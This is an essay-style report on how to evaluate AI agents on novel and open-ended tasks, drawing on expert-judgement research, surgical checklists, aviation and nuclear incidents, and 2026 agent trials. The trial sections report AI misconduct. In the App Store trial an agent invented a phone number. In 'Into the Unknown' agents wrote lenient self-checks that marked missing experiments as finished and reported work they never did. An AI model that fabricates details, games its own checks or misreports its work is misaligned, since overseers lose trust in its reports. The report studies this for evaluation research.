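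Another reason not to treat this as strong evidence against separate novelty scores is that GPT-5.4 gave each task one rating, though whether a feature of a task is novel depends on the system. Averaging four models' results makes this worse, because a broken assumption that defeats one model may not affect the others. A task can also require a new idea in an ordinary environment. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, so perhaps few of them break an agent's assumptions.

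The study is evidence against an easier way of measuring novelty, which is to label existing tasks as familiar or unfamiliar and calculate a score for each group. Tasks with different labels also differ in many other ways, and in this study the labels explained very little. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each task with a changed version of itself.

### Precise and loose instructions

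The researcher guessed that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training and allow steady, measurable improvement. METR has offered a similar explanation for why agents do better on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, than on METR's own task suite. MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications that agents can check their work against, and developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. Either could raise the scores, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from familiarity.

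The precision of a task's instructions is a confounder, a third factor that can make two others look related. An instruction is precise if it determines what counts as success. "Save last week's total for each region in a two-column file" is fairly precise, but "send me something useful about sales" is not. An agent can fail at the loose version even if the work is easy and the folder accepts new files. If unfamiliar tasks also tend to have loose instructions, testers may blame novelty for failures caused by the wording.

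AI made rapid progress in 2026 on mathematics, where tasks are very precise. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised version. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98%. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), AI systems had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

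New results on open problems followed in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous conjecture about where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero. ARC Prize credits a November proof of the full hypothesis to Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

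These problems were extremely difficult and sometimes needed new ideas, but they broke few assumptions because each problem statement specified what would count as an answer. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* adds that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because the answers are right or wrong. Precise tasks may therefore be easier to train on as well as to grade.

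Stating a task precisely is not enough to make it solvable. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and stated each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They allowed every model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models solved none. All the problems were stated precisely, so differences in precision cannot explain why the models solved some of them and not others.

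Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is that expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading agents produced. They conclude that evaluations limited to verifiable tasks don't reliably show whether AI can automate AI research. Thezvi gives some informal support from user experience in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

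On the opposing reading, open-ended work is simply harder or takes longer, and AI will get there later through the same kind of progress. AI is still improving at such work. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and the autumn, and scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, rose from under 1% to at least 62.7% within six months. The comparison with mathematics also involves different systems, since an unreleased model produced OpenAI's October results and earlier agents produced the rejected papers.

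Some of the gap may also come from selective reporting. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, so most attempts produced no manuscript. A researcher who asks an agent for one paper on one topic will notice if it fails. Selective reporting explains less of the gap on FrontierMath, where Epoch AI counts every problem. GPT-6 Astra's 98% there is far above any comparable result in open-ended research.

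The rejected papers and the mathematical results differ in difficulty, specification, grading and the models involved, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the gap. Testers could separate specification from novelty by running the sales report task in four versions, combining a precise or loose instruction with an ordinary or read-only folder. If the loose instruction lowers success in both folders, specification matters on its own. If the read-only folder lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount under both instructions, novelty adds a separate loss. The same people would have to judge all four versions without knowing which folder the agent had used, because a program can grade a report written to the precise instruction but cannot decide whether one written to the loose instruction is useful.

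## When expert judgement does better than a fixed procedure

To judge whether a sales report is useful, testers could ask an experienced manager, or write a scoring formula and have the manager fill in the numbers. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on predictions about people, such as which students will do well or which prisoners will reoffend. The formula is usually more accurate, but it depends on similar past cases, and a pilot or reactor operator may face a situation that has no precedent.

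### The evidence for formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The pattern was much the same for experienced and inexperienced judges, and the experts did relatively worse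 when their information included an interview.

The formula can be very crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. He used each student's exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. These are on different scales, so he first converted each one to a standard score:

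standard score = (applicant's value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 has standard scores of 2 and −1, which add up to 1. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 has standard scores of 0.6 and 1, which add up to 1.6, so the second applicant ranks higher.

This simple sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but Dawes reports that simple sums also predicted better than human judges in four other studies. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

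| What people had to predict | People | Formula imitating each person | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Values that researchers had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

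For the middle column, researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each piece of information, then applied those weights to every case. This imitation did better than the person because it always gave the same answer to the same case. Weights chosen at random, apart from their signs, did about as well as the imitations, so the particular weights people used mattered little.

Someone still has to choose the information that a fixed procedure uses. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and rated how severe the disease was. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they recorded did. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find.

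In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), the rules doctors use to decide whether a patient has a particular disease were rarely better than the doctors' own judgement. No rule in any comparison both missed fewer cases and ruled out the disease in more patients than the doctors did.

### The broken leg

Even Meehl thought that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula based on age, academic subject and introversion gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible person would discard the 90% estimate.

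In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl explains why the formula leaves out broken legs. They are so rare that a researcher could build and check the formula on 750 people without including anyone with a broken leg. Those 750 cases would then contain no information about how a broken leg affects cinema attendance. The researcher still knows the effect, because going to the cinema requires moving about and a broken leg makes that hard. The read-only folder is similar for an agent that has saved a thousand reports without an error.

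Experts who are allowed to overrule a formula see too many exceptions. For a yes-or-no prediction, an override corrects an error if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore reduce errors overall only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases involve a broken leg, and the formula gets all 10 wrong but gets 80% of the rest right. An expert correctly overrules the formula in all 10, but also overrules it in 50 ordinary cases. The formula was right in 40 of those 50, so the expert corrects 20 errors and makes 40 new ones. If the expert had overruled it in only 10 ordinary cases, they would have corrected 12 errors and made 8 new ones.

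*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study of progressive brain disease in which a rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own. When they could see the rule's answer and choose whether to follow it, they got 75% right, which was still worse than following it every time. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) reports a similar result from 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test results ended up with workers who left sooner.

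One reason may be that a formula's mistakes are easy to notice. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although, as far as he knew, nobody had found a clinician who did better. People also remember exceptions, such as a student who succeeded despite a poor test score, more readily than a table of results.

This research shows that experts overrule formulas too often in ordinary cases. It provides much less evidence about how well they handle real "broken legs", the rare facts that a formula doesn't account for, because a study of a few hundred typical cases will contain hardly any. An organisation can still limit the harm from mistaken overrides by asking anyone who overrules a formula to write down the fact that justifies doing so, and later checking how those cases turned out.

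### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professional intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but found that they had studied people working under different conditions.

Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. He had expected them to compare at least two plans, but they usually thought of only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and ran through it mentally, then changed the plan or moved on to another if they saw a problem. In other research that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns detected life-threatening infections before blood tests did. The nurses could not at first explain how, but interviewers who went through particular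 cases with them found a set of warning signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions:

- The environment contains regular cues, so that what a person can observe is reliably related to what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

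Nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares fail the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early twentieth century prided himself on predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

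The results in Dawes's table fit this account fairly well. People were far more accurate at judging ellipses than at the other tasks. For the ellipses, a fixed rule set the values and researchers revealed the right answer after each attempt. Even so, the sum with equal weights was more accurate than people were.

The conditions apply to particular tasks, so someone can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. People also can't tell which of their intuitions come from skill by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring an expert's confidence when deciding whether to trust a judgement, and considering the environment and how much chance the expert has had to learn it.

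When a procedure fails in a wholly new situation, an expert may fail too, because the cues may not mean what they usually do and nobody has had any practice. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Years of fighting other fires had not taught them how such a building behaves.

Wholly new situations are also a problem for formulas. Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula requires a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, confidence that the list of variables is adequate, conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete, and enough benefit to justify the cost. A wholly new situation provides no similar cases and may involve a variable that nobody listed. So neither the studies that favour formulas nor those that favour experts show which would do better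 in such a situation.

Klein emphasises that experienced people can often recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern. A physician, for example, may see that a patient's symptoms don't fit together and start a deliberate search for the cause. This gives experts one advantage over a formula that takes five numbers, which will produce an answer whether or not the case is odd. Noticing that a case is odd is easier than judging one's own intuition, because the expert is comparing the case with many others they have seen. An experienced nurse's remark that something looks odd may therefore deserve attention even if the nurse's explanation for it does not.

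### Reasoning from how a system works

Once a new situation has been recognised, someone still has to decide what to do about it. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, and can change them or invent new ones. For example, a cook with routine expertise can make a sauce well from a recipe, but a cook who also knows that the egg yolk keeps the oil and water from separating can look for another ingredient that does the same when there are no eggs.

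This answers part of the objection based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An adaptive expert does not need to have seen the whole situation before, as long as its parts still follow rules the expert has learned. Meehl's researcher reasoned the same way about the broken leg.

There is some evidence that this ability differs from ordinary experience. Barnett and Koslowski (2002), in *Adaptive Expertise*, gave unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant to restaurant managers and to business consultants who had never worked in one. The consultants did better, and their answers contained more reasoning about causes. The researchers attribute this to the variety of businesses consultants see. But consultants and managers also differ in education and in how often they have to explain their thinking, so variety may not be the only cause.

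Hatano and Inagaki suggested that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if the conditions of their work vary and they can experiment without serious consequences. If so, an organisation that makes cases as uniform as possible may get better results on ordinary days but leave its staff less prepared for unusual ones.

An expert's theory of how a system works can also be wrong, and a coherent theory can make a wrong answer feel certain. Adaptive expertise is therefore safest when the expert can test an idea with a small, reversible action and see the result before doing anything drastic.

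### Checklists in surgery

Most work involves known steps, and the danger is that someone will forget one, which checklists are meant to prevent. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that no sponge is missing.

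Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). They recorded the results of 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which could explain much of the drop in infections.

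The study had no control group of operating rooms without the checklist, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. A general trend is unlikely to be the cause, because the study lasted less than a year. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were collecting data, although the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

One hospital's results are particularly hard to explain by the steps themselves. The researchers tracked six safety measures, and this hospital already carried out all six for 94% of patients. That share did not change, but the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication or greater care during the study might have caused the drop, and chance might explain part of it.

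A much larger study, *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (2014), found no clear benefit. It compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. They reported using the checklist in 98% of operations, but The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape, who doubted this figure because nobody had watched the operations. In his reply in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, one of the researchers on the eight-hospital study, suspected that a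 government order achieves little unless surgical teams also change how they work. He contrasted Ontario with Scotland, where surgical death rates had fallen below 0.5%.

Both men had reasons to defend the checklist, since Gawande had helped to test it and Leape acknowledged "a very strong bias" in its favour in AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation Lucian Leape MD*. Their explanation is plausible, but people could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result unless someone measures how teams use the list.

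Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports that Gawande also argued that the study had too few operations, too many simple cases and too little time. The number of operations matters less than he suggested, because the study's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in deaths of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. The Ontario results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half, as they did in the eight hospitals.

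The simplest explanation may be that Ontario had less to gain from checklists. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Ontario's hospitals started with death and complication rates similar to those found in earlier studies after checklists were introduced. In the eight-hospital study, too, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, and the smaller drop could have been chance.

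Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments introduced the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but again this could have been chance. Reviews that combine many studies also link checklists to fewer deaths and complications, although *Safety of surgery* rated confidence in those reviews "critically low". Checklists probably help teams that use them properly and have been missing important steps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

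A good checklist also leaves room for judgement. Before the first cut, the WHO list requires the surgeon to describe any critical or unexpected steps and the anaesthetist to raise any concerns about the particular patient. The experts have to supply the content of this conversation themselves.

### An emergency without a procedure

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of the separate hydraulic systems that moved the plane's steering surfaces. The plane, a DC-10, could still fly after losing one or two of these systems, but its designers had considered losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The crew radioed the airline's maintenance experts, who had no procedure either.

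The crew used a checklist to shut down the broken engine, then had to improvise. They found they could turn the aircraft by giving one wing engine more power than the other. Denny Fitch, a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger, came forward to work the throttles. The nose kept rising and falling in slow cycles. To damp them, he had to add power as the aircraft descended and reduce it as it climbed, the opposite of what a pilot would normally do. The aircraft crashed on the runway at Sioux City about 44 minutes after the engine failed. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

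The situation partly met Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The engines still affected the aircraft in regular ways, and each change of power produced a visible response, so the crew could learn during the flight. Fitch had also studied the 1985 crash of Japan Airlines Flight 123, which had lost its hydraulics too, and had practised flying with only the throttles in a simulator. The emergency was therefore not entirely new to him, although the people who wrote the procedures had not foreseen it.

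A single success is weak evidence that judgement is reliable. The Japanese crew also tried to steer with their engines, and 520 people died. After the Iowa crash, pilots in a simulator could not reliably repeat even what the United crew had done, and US investigators concluded that training crews to land in this condition was not practical. Once engineers knew this kind of failure was possible, they could prepare for it. In 1995, NASA landed a large airliner using software that steered by engine power alone.

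### Procedures that work before the cause is known

In an emergency procedure, the operator usually first identifies what has gone wrong and then follows the instructions for that fault. This fails if the operator misdiagnoses the fault, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

A valve opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, but it only showed that the signal to close had been sent. Another instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the system. Normally, this meant the reactor had plenty of water, and the operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water. But the level was high only because the valve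 at the top of the tank was open. The reactor itself was running dry, and about half the core melted.

The operators at Three Mile Island were trained and experienced, but a cue they relied on was no longer valid. Some people already knew the fault could happen, because the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency pumps. That warning did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island.

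US regulators then required plants to improve their emergency procedures, and the industry developed procedures based on symptoms. Operators can follow these without first identifying the fault. They check a short list of safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and keeping water carrying heat away from the core, and restore any that are failing.

One important symptom is the subcooling margin:

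subcooling margin = boiling point at the current pressure − water temperature

At 70 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 286°C, so water leaving the core at 260°C stays liquid with a margin of 26°C. If that margin falls to zero, steam may start to form around the fuel. Operators need to keep adding water whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of. The operators at Three Mile Island had temperature and pressure readings but no instrument that combined them into a margin, though regulators later required one.

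Symptom-based procedures work in some unforeseen situations because many different faults threaten a reactor's core in the same few ways. Experts who understand the reactor can therefore write the response in advance without listing every cause. In effect, they do an adaptive expert's reasoning beforehand, when they have time to check it.

Operators still need judgement even when they have procedures to follow. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) gave crews difficult simulated emergencies and found that crews following the procedures still had to work out for themselves what was happening, because the written steps did not always suit the situation. The procedures also depend on working instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut power to much of the control rooms, and operators had to connect car batteries to read some of their gauges.

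### Matching the method to the situation

Perrow sorted work by how often exceptions occur and whether a known method resolves them. The evidence on people suggests also considering how quickly and clearly someone learns whether a decision was right, and how much harm an error does.

| Situation | Does it recur? | Is there a known method? | Feedback | Cost of error | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
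| Saving a weekly report in the usual folder | Often | Yes | Immediate | Usually low | Fixed procedure with an automatic check |
| Counting sponges after an operation | Often | Yes | A missed sponge may go unnoticed for months | High | Checklist that the whole team uses |
| Deciding who gets a loan | Often | A formula based on past loans | Slow, but lenders can record it | Moderate per loan | Formula, with rare overrides and a record of the reasons |
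| Spotting an infection in a newborn | Often | In part | Quick, from tests and the infant's condition | Very high | Experienced nurses, with tests to check their judgement |
| Forecasting politics decades ahead | Rarely in the same form | No | Late and ambiguous | Varies | Little trust in either method, and plans that allow for error |
| A reactor losing water for an unknown reason | Rarely | Yes, for the symptoms | Quick if the instruments work | Extreme | Symptom-based procedure, with experts watching for signs that it does not fit |
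| An aircraft losing all its hydraulics | Almost never | No | Quick, from the aircraft's response | Extreme | Experts who know how the aircraft works and can test small changes first |

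## Expert grading of open-ended AI work

Testers also have to choose whether a fixed procedure or an expert grades an AI agent's work. In 2026, researchers tried several ways of involving experts in grading open-ended work, and their results give quite different impressions of how good the agents are.

### Testing agents outside benchmarks

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026) argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. Tasks that a program can grade are also easy to train on, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar tasks. Automatic tests also set a lower standard than people apply at work. For example, many software fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

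A low score can mislead for other reasons. An agent may fail a task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, even though it could do everything else. A person could solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, but couldn't do this for hundreds of runs. Testers also can't spend much on each task in a large benchmark, whereas one trial in which Claude built a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

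Kapoor and colleagues call the alternative an open-world evaluation and describe it by five loose criteria:

- The agent works in a real setting instead of a sealed-off copy.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a small set.
- People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading logs of what the agent did, not by calculating an average score.

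An evaluation does not have to meet all five criteria. Claude built the compiler in a sealed environment, but the trial still counts because it was a single long task and researchers assessed it by examining the work. In another trial, Claude ran a small shop, and Wall Street Journal journalists talked it into giving away all the products.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these trials are hard to repeat, partly because the internet changes and may later contain a solution. The trials are also a poor way to compare agents, since results may vary more between runs than between agents. When people help an agent, it is harder to tell how much it did alone. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full.

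A single success shows that an agent can do the task at least sometimes, though not how reliably. A single failure is harder to interpret, since the agent might have succeeded with a better harness. Open-world evaluations are therefore most useful as early warnings of what agents may soon do routinely.

### An iPhone app with an invented phone number

To run such trials regularly, Kapoor and colleagues formed CRUX, a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and civil society. For the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers cared less about the programming than about whether the agent could handle Apple's certificates, forms and review process. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and did two practice runs without contacting Apple.

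In the real run, the agent built an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Building and submitting it cost about $25, but the whole trial cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a way to cut the cost of these checks from $35 an hour to $3.

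Kapoor and colleagues counted two errors by the agent. It could not find login details they had given it earlier, so they had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers missed the invented number until a later round of checking. Besides helping with the login, they intervened four times because of Apple's rules or problems with the setup.

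A program that checked only whether the app had reached the store would have recorded a success. The researchers read the logs and found something an owner would want to know, but they found it late, so they now plan to monitor agents while they work. The trial also didn't test how the agent would respond to objections from Apple's reviewers, because they raised none.

### Authors who grade an agent's answer to their own question

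Research has no equivalent of Apple's approval, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a "shadow evaluation". An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up their findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

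The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from the data a model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing credit. The authors gave the agent's personas paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and its paper on tables 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject".

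The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. This surprised the team, since nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons why the papers were still poor:

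- The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research. They rejected ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.
- They did not backtrack far enough. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never started again with a new approach.
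- They managed their resources badly, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this "proof by example". The researchers agreed less about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had fixated on an early conclusion.

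To test whether OpenClaw caused the failures, the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent used a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But like the earlier agent, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one or write the paper. The harness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although developers have since released stronger models.

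The grading was open to bias. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Nguyen and David Africa, the two graders quoted in the results, also coauthored the evaluation. The team disclosed that some of its core members had publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely.

Bias can't explain the page limit or the hand-picked data. A separate reviewing agent that was given only the finished papers also never recommended accepting them, though it might have rejected any paper. A larger gap in the evidence is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months and far more computing time. The scores would be easier to interpret if graders marked the agent's paper alongside one by a researcher new to the topic, without knowing which was which.

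### Conditions written before the work

Experts can also set their standard before they see any work. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their papers and said what each study would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. The agents could see all the conditions from the start.

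Nine agents each wrote a paper on every topic, for a total of 135. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper against the rubrics four times, using the paper's code and logs as evidence. A paper met a condition only if it passed that condition at least three times.

| Group of conditions | What the paper needed | Papers that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Claims that match the code and logs | 21 of 135 |
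| Completeness | Every required file and record | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | The scientist's standard for a successful study | 0 of 135 |

Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, and two other models wrote the rest.

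Integrity failures can happen without deliberate deception. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. It then wrote a completeness check based on the program's list of experiments instead of the original plan, so the check showed all 41 experiments as finished although four from the plan were missing. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58. In 34, the agent noticed a missed requirement but carried on without fixing it, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations.

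The zero in the table understates how close the agents came to success, because a paper failed if it missed even one of many conditions. Many papers had record-keeping failures (128 lacked a required file or log), but 83 missed a scientific target. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with four of its 15 papers meeting at least 90% of the scientist's conditions for success. No human team attempted the studies, so nobody knows how often a competent scientist would meet every condition.

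### Checking the AI judge against the scientists

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous AI-written papers on their own topic and asked three questions about each. They split the answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed. The percentages in the table are averages across papers.

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered |
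|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the standard of your original paper? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The judge was therefore good at applying conditions that scientists had stated in advance, but worse at judging overall quality. If every criticism counts equally, the rubric covered 55 of the 73 criticisms about quality, and the judge agreed with 35, or 48% of the 73. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had given the paper good marks on this point because the paper compared the method with many others. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

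This check can reveal faults that the judge missed, but not faults that it wrongly reported, because it starts from the scientists' criticisms. The questions also did not ask scientists to compare the papers with the logs, so the figure of 114 integrity failures has less support than the 100% agreement might suggest. When the judge marked 52 papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of them, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra also marked its own papers as well as its competitors', so it may have favoured its own, though none of them met every condition.

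### Better than experts when there is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a much more positive result on a narrower part of research. It tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The eight tasks came from AI research and included selecting training data and making models resist harmful prompts. On each task, the model described an experiment, and a separate agent wrote the code, ran it and reported a score. The model then chose the next experiment. Human experts worked the same way, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor.

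The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task and used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It did so on seven tasks because it refused the eighth. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

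Newer models explain only part of the difference from the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in *TasteVal* (interval 0.45 to 1.78), so it was roughly level with the best expert attempts. But in *TasteVal* it had a clear goal and saw a score after each experiment, whereas in the shadow evaluations it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

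Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by hiding it, and the method of calculating it, on four tasks. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance. The experts also worked only with the scores visible, so the test does not show whether people would have coped better without them.

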